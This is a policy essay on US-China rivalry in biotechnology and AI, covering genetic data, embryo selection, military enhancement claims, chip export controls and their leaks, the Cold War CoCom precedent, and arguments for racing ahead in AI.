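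The licensing figures need the most care. In these deals, a foreign company buys the right to develop and sell a Chinese drug. Xinhua's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026) puts the deals' value at about $130 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, but most of that depends on the drugs succeeding. For example, the German company Bayer will pay Hansoh Pharma $150 million upfront for a cancer drug and up to $3.1 billion later, so less than 5 per cent of the maximum price is certain. Chinese startups license their drugs because they have few other ways to raise money. American startups can more easily sell the whole company, and they accounted for 91 per cent of the value of takeovers in the same period.

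A Chinese lead in inventing medicines would also help American patients, but Beijing might cut off supplies. The commission's report opens with an imaginary crisis over Taiwan in which China withholds a cure for cancer and Americans demand that their government abandon the island. A licence gives some protection, because the foreign company owns the rights outside China, but it helps less if a Chinese factory makes the drug. In an industry survey cited by The Legal 500, 52 per cent of companies said that moving production of a drug already on sale could take two to eight years.

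The risk that China could cut off supplies is the best argument for moving quickly in biotechnology, since a cut-off could hurt within weeks and preparing for one takes years. But the United States can build stockpiles and find second suppliers without treating its citizens as China does.

### Genetic data

AI has made biological data more valuable, because models that design drugs or predict the effects of genes are trained on it. China has gathered such data in ways that no democracy should copy. According to the commission, the authorities in Xinjiang have collected genomic data on millions of people to identify ethnic Uyghurs, as part of a wider system of repression.

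BGI, a Shenzhen company that reads DNA on a vast scale, is central to American fears. Drexel's essay in The New Atlantis cites a 2021 Reuters investigation that found BGI had developed its prenatal test with the Chinese army and used it to improve "population quality". In October 2026 the United States barred imports from BGI and two affiliates, alleging links to forced labour and support for genetic testing in Xinjiang. BGI denied using forced labour. It also says it is privately owned and has no access to Americans' genetic data, according to Boston 25 News' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*.

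China also restricts access to the data it collects. A 2020 law requires companies to share biosecurity data with a national data bank. The law can be read broadly to cover tissue, DNA samples and clinical trial results. The commission accuses China of using other countries' open databases while closing its own.

The American answer would be a Web of Biological Data, a single website where researchers could find and use data from many laboratories. NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* argues that such data are now so scattered and inconsistently labelled that combining them can take months. In June 2026, senators and representatives introduced a bill to create the system. NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $340 million over the first three years and $80 million a year after that. A national laboratory would test a first version within two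 years and complete the system within five.

The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) leaves every existing rule on privacy, informed consent and re-identification in force. It also requires stricter access controls for more sensitive data, and outside checks of the system's security. But the bill gives no new rights to the people whose data the system would hold, and it does not forbid police or immigration officers from using the data. That is a serious omission, given that other federal databases were merged in 2025. The bill also reserves no seat for patients or privacy specialists on the 12-member advisory board, and it exempts the board from the law that requires most federal advisory committees to meet in public.

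Existing privacy rules may also protect people less as AI improves. Laboratories usually remove names from genetic data, but a genome identifies its owner and partly identifies that person's relatives. Drexel mentions a Chinese AI model that draws a three-dimensional face from traces of DNA. The research consortium EBRC (2026) recommends managed access, in which the government makes data easy for approved researchers to use while keeping sensitive material secure. Federal agencies are already pooling biological data for AI, and this may grow whatever rules Congress chooses.

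The commission's best example suggests that the United States would lose little by collecting data only from people who agree. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a public database that scientists had built over decades, mostly one protein at a time. Strict standards made the data useful. Sequencing animals, plants and microbes doesn't compromise anyone's privacy, and the commission says the country has a particular shortage of this data. It proposes to start collecting it in five national parks.

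Human data are harder to do without in medicine, and China's size and lack of restraint give it an advantage in collecting them. But volunteers can also supply these data, as they already do for All of Us, a large programme run by the National Institutes of Health. If the United States refused to build any shared database, it would probably fall behind in drug discovery over five or ten years. Refusing to take DNA by force, or to hand medical samples to the police, would put it at very little disadvantage in the short or long term.

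### Choosing and editing embryos

Drexel's essay has the subtitle "We're worrying about the wrong arms race with China." He thinks genetic selection is a more concrete and immediate danger than superintelligent AI, and his argument runs through several technologies:

1. Most human traits depend on many genes working together, in patterns too complex for people to work out. AI is good at such patterns. One model, Evo 2, has learned from almost 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world.
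2. Better predictions make it more useful to choose between embryos, which parents can already do through IVF.
3. A technique called in vitro gametogenesis, which turns skin or other ordinary cells into eggs and sperm, could give each couple a huge number of embryos to choose from. It has produced healthy mice.
4. China has the talent, the data and the willingness to use these methods, and American controls on advanced chips do little to stop it, because AI for genetics needs less computing power than the largest general models.

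Drexel expects this kind of selection to arrive before the precise editing of embryos, which is riskier. A rough calculation shows how much each advance would add. Suppose that a genetic score explains 5 per cent of the variation in IQ between people. IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, so the score's is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. Among one couple's embryos it falls to about 2.4 points, because full siblings share many of their genes. If the parents pick the highest-scoring of ten embryos, it will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the couple's average, a gain of about 4 points. The table also shows the gain if AI produced a score that explained 20 per cent, though both percentages are invented.

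| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 5% of variation | Score explains 20% of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 8 points | 15 points |

With 100 times as many embryos, the gain roughly doubles, and a fourfold improvement in the score has about the same effect. Drexel is therefore right that the two advances together matter much more than either alone. But these figures are on the high side, because genetic scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than between strangers, and many embryos never lead to a birth.

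The effect on a country's strength would also be very slow. Suppose a government began in 2030 and one in ten children born after that came from such selection. In 2060 the oldest would be 30, and selected people would make up about 2.5 per cent of a workforce aged 20 to 60. Even a gain of 15 points each would raise the workforce's average by less than half a point. A few more exceptional scientists might matter more than the average, but they would still need decades to grow up and train.

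Even so, China's intentions are worrying. Drexel points to the country's 1994 eugenics law, later renamed, and to the forced sterilisation of Uyghur women. Chinese scientists have also gone further in animal experiments than most Western scientists would. In 2019 a laboratory reported putting a human gene involved in brain development into 11 macaque monkeys. Six died, were aborted or were put down, and the researchers said the others performed better on mental tests.

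The best-known case is He Jiankui's. In 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Communist Party newspaper at first called this a "splendid triumph". After an international outcry, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The commission calls him "ostensibly rogue", hinting at official support. The early praise fits that suspicion, but China's later restrictions do not. In 2021 it made implanting an edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases, and in 2024 it issued ethical guidelines against clinical research of this kind.

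The United States has no equivalent criminal law. Instead, since 2015, Congress has used its yearly spending acts to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any request to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. That rules out a lawful trial for as long as Congress renews the ban. Private laboratories can still edit embryos for research in many states. According to Drexel, He Jiankui has since planned to open a laboratory in Austin, Texas.

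Americans have more freedom than Chinese parents to choose between unedited embryos. No federal law limits the traits a company may screen for, so American firms offer predictions about obesity and intelligence. Chinese rules allow clinics to test embryos for medical reasons and forbid them to select a child's sex without one. If the United States matched China's current rules on screening, it would therefore restrict its own companies. Americans should be concerned about the difference in state power. If the Chinese government decided to promote selection, it could pressure parents in ways that no American government lawfully could. American parents might then feel pressure from their neighbours and from companies rather than from the state.

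Rivalry therefore gives the United States little reason to hurry. It would also be wise to wait and see how children born from edited embryos fare, because editing mistakes can pass to later generations, and neither courts nor Congress can reverse them.

Drexel's stronger argument for acting soon is that the first country to offer a technique can influence what people elsewhere come to regard as ethically normal. He also suggests that BGI's sales of prenatal tests in Europe and elsewhere help to lower their price, perhaps enough for China to make them mandatory at home. He suggests that the United States first work out which uses it accepts, and perhaps then lead other countries in a declaration like the one the State Department launched on military AI. He doesn't call for the United States to start breeding more intelligent children.

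### Enhanced soldiers

The commission's most alarming claims concern China's armed forces. It warns of "genetically enhanced PLA [People's Liberation Army] super-soldiers" whose intelligence has merged with AI, and says drone warfare will look quaint beside them. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that China had run tests on soldiers in the hope of giving them biologically enhanced abilities. He published no evidence, and the Chinese government denied the claim. In an interview for CBN News' *Alarm Sounded*, Young said Chinese biotechnology was specifically focused on helping the country's "war fighters", but that could equally describe research into ordinary treatments for wounds.

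The public evidence supports much less than these statements claim. It shows that the Chinese military wants to use biotechnology, that it worked with BGI on a prenatal test, and that the Party has long called for "population improvement". BGI has also looked for the genetic basis of IQ. None of this shows that China has an enhanced soldier or is close to having one. China might be doing secret research, as the Soviet Union did in its Biopreparat bioweapons program, but a laboratory would probably be easier to hide than a regiment of people with unusual abilities.

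American work on the subject is better documented, because much of it is public. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, has supported several projects that go beyond treating wounds:

- In 2017 it began paying for research on stimulating nerves so that people learn skills such as foreign languages faster.
- In 2018 it announced a programme to adjust the activity of people's genes temporarily, to protect them from dangers such as influenza and radiation.
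- In 2019 it funded six teams to develop links between the brain and a computer that need no surgery. It wanted healthy troops to be able to use them, for example to control drones.

DARPA is also developing blood products that need no refrigeration, which would save lives without changing what a healthy soldier can do. A Chinese official who read only the descriptions of the other projects could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted super-soldiers. This is Jervis's problem of telling offensive and defensive preparations apart. Research that protects troops from radiation also helps them fight in places that would kill their opponents.

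How soon abstaining would matter depends on the method. An embryo edited in 2027 could not become a soldier until about 2046, by which time machines may do much of the fighting. Drugs, brain implants and gene therapies for adults could make a difference within a few years if they worked, though nobody has shown publicly that editing a healthy adult's genes makes a better soldier. Protection against disease, radiation and blood loss would be useful at once, and a country that refused to develop it would endanger its own troops for no good reason.

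Enhancements can also harm the people who receive them. Armed forces have given pilots amphetamines to keep them awake since the Second World War. In April 2002 an American pilot who had taken them mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. His lawyers blamed the pills, but the Air Force blamed the pilots' conduct. A soldier who doubts that a drug or an implant is safe may find it hard to refuse, especially if promotion depends on it. The commission recommends that the Pentagon consult people outside it and define principles for the ethical use of biotechnology. If those principles let soldiers refuse anything that permanently alters a healthy body, the armed forces would give up few enhancements that have been shown to work.

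### Will rivals wait?

In the Hastings Center's *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race*, political scientist Yelena Biberman and bioethicist Jonathan Moreno seek to prevent this kind of competition. The paper is mainly about weapons and the misuse of genetic data, and does not discuss selecting children. They fear that gene editing and AI will remove the practical obstacles that made earlier biological weapons unattractive. They cite a 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed genetics among the sciences that would produce new weapons, and a 2020 Chinese military textbook that mentions attacks on particular ethnic groups. They call on scientists and bioethicists to agree on guidance before an arms race begins.

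The essay's evidence shows that military thinkers have considered such weapons, but it reveals much less about what anyone is building. A textbook may list a form of attack because its writers fear it. American intelligence officials, for example, described gene editing as a potential weapon of mass destruction in 2016. The essay is also vague about what the guidance would require, and doesn't explain how the guidance would restrain a government prepared to break a treaty.

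An obvious objection to the essay is that rivals won't wait for ethicists to confer. The commission wasn't answering the essay, but it takes this view, writing that biotechnology will shape warfare whether or not the United States leads, and that there is "no sensible choice" except to keep overwhelming superiority. Yet in the same sentence it insists that the United States maintain its ban on biological weapons. So even the commission thinks a country can refuse to build one kind of biotechnology, whatever its rivals do, and protect itself with better detection, vaccines and treatments.

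The commission never explains why the same reasoning should apply only to weapons. The United States would need a vaccine within months if a rival released an engineered germ, so it would be reckless to put off learning how to make one quickly. If a rival began selecting embryos for intelligence, there would be nothing to defend against for about 20 years.

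## Can technology controls protect a lead?

A country can wait to see how a rival's embryo selection turns out. Waiting is riskier in AI, where a new model could threaten the country's computer networks within months. Some people who want the United States to adopt AI carefully therefore also want to slow China down. Their main tool is export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring a technology to named countries or buyers.

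In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that companies should improve their models more slowly, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backs keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that a slowdown doesn't let Beijing pull ahead.

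Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States leads by six months and controls add another six. It could then take up to a year longer to test models and write laws before China drew level, but any months it used for one delay would not be available for a later one.

Using technology controls to protect a lead works only if the technology has a bottleneck, the allies who help supply it cooperate, and the United States uses the time gained to proceed carefully. Chips nearly meet the first condition because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the industry. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor that the United States can control. Biotechnology has no similar bottleneck, and China is a major supplier, so the BIOSECURE Act restricts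 what Americans buy rather than what they sell.

### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security scores each chip's performance by multiplying the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send chips above a set score to China, and officials normally refuse to grant one.

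Chip designers respond by making chips that fall just below the limits. The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with one another. Nvidia slowed the exchange and sold the A800 and H800 to China. In October 2023 the bureau stopped considering exchange speed and controlled most chips that scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia then offered the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, so it runs trained models well.

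Other controls are meant to stop China from making such chips itself. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can make fairly advanced chips with an older type of machine, but more of them are faulty.

The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, also extends American controls to foreign products that depend on American technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a Texas National Security Review study of past and present controls, quotes an expert who says that virtually no chip factory can do without American tools or design software. Since December 2024, a single American chip in a foreign plant can be enough for Washington to claim control over some of the chipmaking equipment made there.

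### Tightening and loosening since 2022

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New score limits, and licences for shipments to 43 more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-speed memory, 24 more types of equipment and more foreign-made goods | Tighter |
| Spring 2025 | Controls on the H20 and on chip design software | Tighter |
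| August 2025 | Sales of both allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials consider sales of the H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

President Trump reportedly allowed H20 sales again in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to show that American customers won't have to wait longer, that shipments to China won't exceed half of those to American customers, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. Within nine months, Washington went from blocking the H20 to considering sales of a chip with more than six times its score.

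Beijing in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make its companies buy Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. But ByteDance and Alibaba still applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. American officials returned the applications without acting on them.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent access to them in foreign data centres. Pressure to stop this grew after reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation, had helped chips reach Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before providing advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese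 companies more than a small amount of compute. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points on the performance scale, or about 760 H100s.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. It formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped exports to most of the world but which officials never enforced.

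The new rule's effect will depend on how officials judge applications, which they have not explained. The rule exempts compute used only for recommending products or videos. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* raises concerns about this exemption because the largest provider in the Malaysian state of Johor earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out compute was not an export, and had asked Congress for more power over it.

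### Effects on Chinese compute

The controls have left China short of chips, but they have also leaked badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that rented chips abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at about a fifth of all compute, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It calls its numbers illustrative. If they are roughly right, around two-fifths of China's compute came through routes that the controls either didn't cover or didn't stop.

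Smuggling is hard to stop because chips are valuable and small enough to fit in a shoebox. American officials say a Chinese buyer can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to uncover it, if they ever do. One company, Megaspeed, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The memory maker CXMT has started producing a type of fast memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of this output is usable. Yet the bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Both forecasts could be right, because Chinese chipmakers can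 supply most of their home market while producing little by world standards, especially if foreign chips are no longer sold there.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two policies. In one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, the government strictly polices smuggling and renting and stops sales of the H200. The table gives Rhodium's estimates of the ratio of United States compute to Chinese companies' compute under each policy.

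| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips to China through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce controls strictly | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement widens the gap in every case, but it matters much less by 2030 if Chinese chip factories succeed. Controls on chipmaking equipment may therefore do more in the long run than controls on chips. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent compromise between the two policies is most likely.

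ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the rental rule alone would put Chinese companies a little over a month further behind in compute for every 10% of China's rented compute it stops. Stopping half would gain the United States a little over five months.

### Effects on Chinese models

A shortage of chips does not make models proportionally worse. If each country's compute doubled every year, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute would be nearly three years behind in compute. Yet China's best models trail American ones by months.

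Chinese developers have found several ways to cope with the controls. They link large numbers of weaker chips, which takes more money and electricity. One expert whom Lind and Mastanduno quote thought that a Chinese company might need 3,000 H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Chinese developers also write more efficient software and use distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to an American model and training their own on the answers. A company that comes second also has the advantage of already knowing which methods work.

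DeepSeek's R1, trained on fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals, convinced many people in 2025 that controls had failed. More recent models are weaker evidence for that. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese companies had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. If he is right, the companies got around the controls, so their models don't show what Chinese companies could do if the controls were effective. DeepSeek's next model, V5, may soon provide a better test, because the company has been training it on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

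Chinese executives expect the new rule to hurt their companies. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts it would slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models and delay updates. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years. Executives with disappointing models have a reason to blame chips, but these statements are more believable because admitting a shortage to investors can also hurt a company. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, wrote a widely shared post about the "darkest hour" of Chinese AI models. It has since disappeared from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

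These are forecasts, since the rule is only weeks old. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects a lag of up to nine months. Even if that happens, it will be hard to tell how much of the lag was caused by a shortage of chips, because American companies have begun blocking distillation at the same time and Chinese startups are short of money as well as compute, as Chan told Congress.

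The controls also matter much less for companies that build AI into products. Jia Zijian, founder of the education firm Inspired AI, told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times that few such companies train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the best chips. The controls therefore do little to slow the spread of AI, a priority in Beijing's plans. They do more for Americans who fear a sudden Chinese breakthrough than for those who fear slowly losing markets.

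### The Cold War precedent

The United States has tried something similar before. In 1949, it and several allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Officials met regularly in Paris to agree on which goods to control, such as computers and metalworking machines. CoCom lasted until 1994.

Technology controls probably slowed the Soviet Union. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. But the Soviets devoted about a thousand intelligence agents to stealing technology, and the Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Lind and Mastanduno think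 it is difficult to separate the effect of controls from the other things that held the Soviets back.

CoCom worked best in the 1960s, when its members kept to a short list of goods with clear military value. They belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union and did at most 10 per cent of their trade with its bloc. CoCom's decisions also applied to every member at once, so no company lost customers to a competitor in another member country.

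Cold War export controls weakened when member countries stopped trusting one another to keep the rules. In the 1970s they granted thousands of exceptions a year. Toshiba Machine of Japan refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. The Soviets used Toshiba's machines to make quieter propellers for their submarines, and NATO then struggled to track the submarines. American officials kept adding goods to the control list, including ordinary personal computers. After Washington imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union in 1981 and extended them to European companies, European governments told those companies to ignore the sanctions.

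The Soviet economic system held back the country's technology at least as much as CoCom's export controls did. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. Those at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it said to use both hands and make three turns anticlockwise.

Lind and Mastanduno think the task is harder now mainly because China is a better-run and better-connected opponent. Its companies absorb foreign technology and improve on it, as they did with solar panels and batteries. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the Netherlands faces no direct threat from it. No body like CoCom coordinates the controls. When the United States announces a restriction before its allies do, Chinese companies stockpile equipment in the meantime.

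The United States and its close allies still dominate the most advanced technology, so in that respect conditions are at least as good as they were for CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno go too far when they suggest that controls may be improving Chinese technology. Scarcity has made Chinese engineers inventive, but nobody knows what the same engineers would have done with plenty of chips, and in late 2026 their employers were still asking for more. The study's advice to keep the control list short has better support from experience in both the 1960s and the 1980s.

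### Self-sufficiency, revenue and retaliation

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others argue that controls push China to make its own chips and that selling to China would keep it dependent. This is partly true. Tencent plans to spend more on Chinese chips, and Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled to a fifth between 2023 and 2025. Once companies have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they may not switch back.

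Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry for years before the controls. Beijing also turned down the H200, the best chip Washington was offering to sell it, which suggests that it does not intend to stay dependent, whatever American policy is. Chip controls probably do speed up its efforts somewhat, by guaranteeing customers for Chinese suppliers, and the delay they provide will shrink as those suppliers improve.

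Controls also cost American companies money that they could spend on research. When Washington restricted satellite exports, foreign manufacturers began avoiding American parts, and the American share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. The loss is smaller while demand for AI chips exceeds supply, because Nvidia can find other buyers for the chips it doesn't send to China. The January 2026 rule reflects such a shortage, since it requires exporters to promise that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. The loss will grow if supply catches up with demand.

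Chinese retaliation has already changed American policy. China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. The United States had long claimed control over foreign goods that contained American technology, and China was now copying that approach. In November both governments suspended these measures for a year.

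The United States can reduce its exposure by opening mines and refineries, but that takes years. Until then, each new control carries a risk for American factories. Trading the H20 for minerals also suggested to Beijing that pressure works, and to American allies that Washington might sell China the technology it was asking them to withhold.

### How controls look from Beijing

In a security dilemma, a state's intentions matter less than what its rival can see. American officials first described their policy as a high fence around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses. China can at least partly distinguish a policy that narrow from an attempt to keep it poor.

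The yard has grown since, and the difference is harder to see. After the November rule, the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung began pausing some shipments to Chinese phonemakers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. China's commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-owned Global Times describing even Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". The newspaper speaks for a government that wants the controls removed, but China does have reason to object to a plan in which Americans decide how fast both countries move.

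Wright (2026) warns in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* that China would have more reason to strike first if the American lead grew just as AI became powerful enough to give one country dominance. China might attack Taiwan, whose factories make the advanced chips that flow to the West but not to China. Technology controls make such an attack more tempting in one respect, because China would lose less if the factories were destroyed when it already can't buy their best chips. But a war over Taiwan would still be enormously dangerous for China, so the American lead would probably have to become much more frightening than it is today to provoke one.

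Anthropic thinks a large lead would make the world safer. In a close race, it argues, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. This is plausible. Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go better when the United States is well ahead, but the Cold War offers little support for that. The Soviet Union rejected inspections when it was behind and accepted limits on missiles when it was roughly equal.

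### Watching trade, research and people

A government can't enforce controls without knowing who has the technology. Under the November rule, chip suppliers have to keep records of their checks on foreign data centres, including whether Chinese companies own any of the customers directly or indirectly. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve. On 30 November Nvidia said it had deployed technology to track where its chips are.

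Checks on chip buyers resemble the ones banks make on their customers, and tracking a chip is very different from tracking a person. But technology is also what people know. In 1976 a Pentagon report defined technology as know-how rather than products, and officials then began to restrict much more. Today the United States asks Dutch and Japanese companies not to let their engineers service machines in China. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened to revoke the visas of Chinese students, of whom there are hundreds of thousands.

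Controls come closest to realising Bellafiore's fear when they target stolen know-how. Like the loyalty programme of the 1940s, the search could spread beyond actual spies to anyone born in China. That would also be self-defeating, because Chinese researchers help American companies lead. Checking what a data centre does with its chips poses little threat to anyone's freedom, and a government that relied mainly on such checks would have less need to investigate students.

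### Would the United States use the time?

The controls can delay China without making the United States any more careful. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic's May 2026 paper recommended tighter controls and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Many supporters of controls want a larger lead but have no plan to use any of it to develop AI more carefully.

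*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast companies let AI build its own successors, while "holding the line on export controls". The plan needs both the laws and the controls, because a company that spends six extra months testing a model may lose its customers to another American company, which export controls do not slow down.

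## Does faster development bring security?

A country can protect its lead in a technology by slowing its rival with export controls, or by speeding up its own development, with the government funding the technology and removing obstacles to it. The United States does both, but the two approaches burden different groups. Chip controls mainly burden foreign buyers and the companies that supply them. Faster development at home affects the country's own workers, schools and courts sooner, and leaves less time to prepare for those effects.

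### The case for speed

The Trump administration made faster AI development official policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's opening statement (reproduced on Chiang's personal website) calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance a "national security imperative". David Sacks said the country had to win the AI race to "remain the leading economic and military power", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

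McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* explains that the plan directs agencies to remove rules that might slow AI and to issue permits for data centres faster, although its goals are not binding. AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*, also lists more cautious measures: retraining for workers, safeguards against deepfakes, tests of what models can do, and protection against biological threats.

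Karp and Zamiska's case in *The Technological Republic* is narrower, because it concerns military technology. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) traces part of this reasoning to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski. Organski thought peace was more likely when one side was much stronger, because that side could get what it wanted without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to attack.

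One argument for speed is that a lead over China would give the United States time to be cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to a summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to make its AI safe, and could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

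Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but a lead of one or two months would not. Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 fall between the two, at about three to nine months.

Whether faster development widens the US lead depends on what China does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States is 4 years from a dangerous level of AI and China is 4.5 years from it.

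| Who doubles their pace | US gets there after | China gets there after | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 years | 4.5 years | 6 months |
| Only the United States | 2 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Both | 2 years | 2.25 years | 3 months |

If only the United States speeds up, its lead grows by two years. China still reaches the same capability after 4.5 years, so the United States gains no extra time overall, but it can spend more than half of that time studying an existing system rather than guessing about a future one. This helps because some safety problems may appear only in the most capable models. But if China keeps pace, both countries lose half their time to prepare, and the American lead shrinks.

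### How long does a lead last?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He thinks this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that getting ahead makes a country safer overall, despite the new dangers.

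His evidence on leads is now mostly history. It compares the best American and Chinese models on three measures.

| Measure | American lead at first | American lead later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, a mathematics test | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

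These figures exaggerate how far China caught up. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so two models that do very well on an easy test look equal even if one is much better at hard tasks. The American lead has since lasted longer than Abiri expected. A country can stay six months ahead for years if both countries keep improving, even though each advantage soon disappears.

Abiri is more persuasive about how knowledge spreads. The price of running a model at a given level of ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. About two-thirds of the large general-purpose models released in 2023 were open, and 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. Companies also lose secrets to hackers. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), which Abiri quotes, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. If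 so, American spending on faster development also helps China develop faster, which moves the two countries towards the bottom row of the earlier table.

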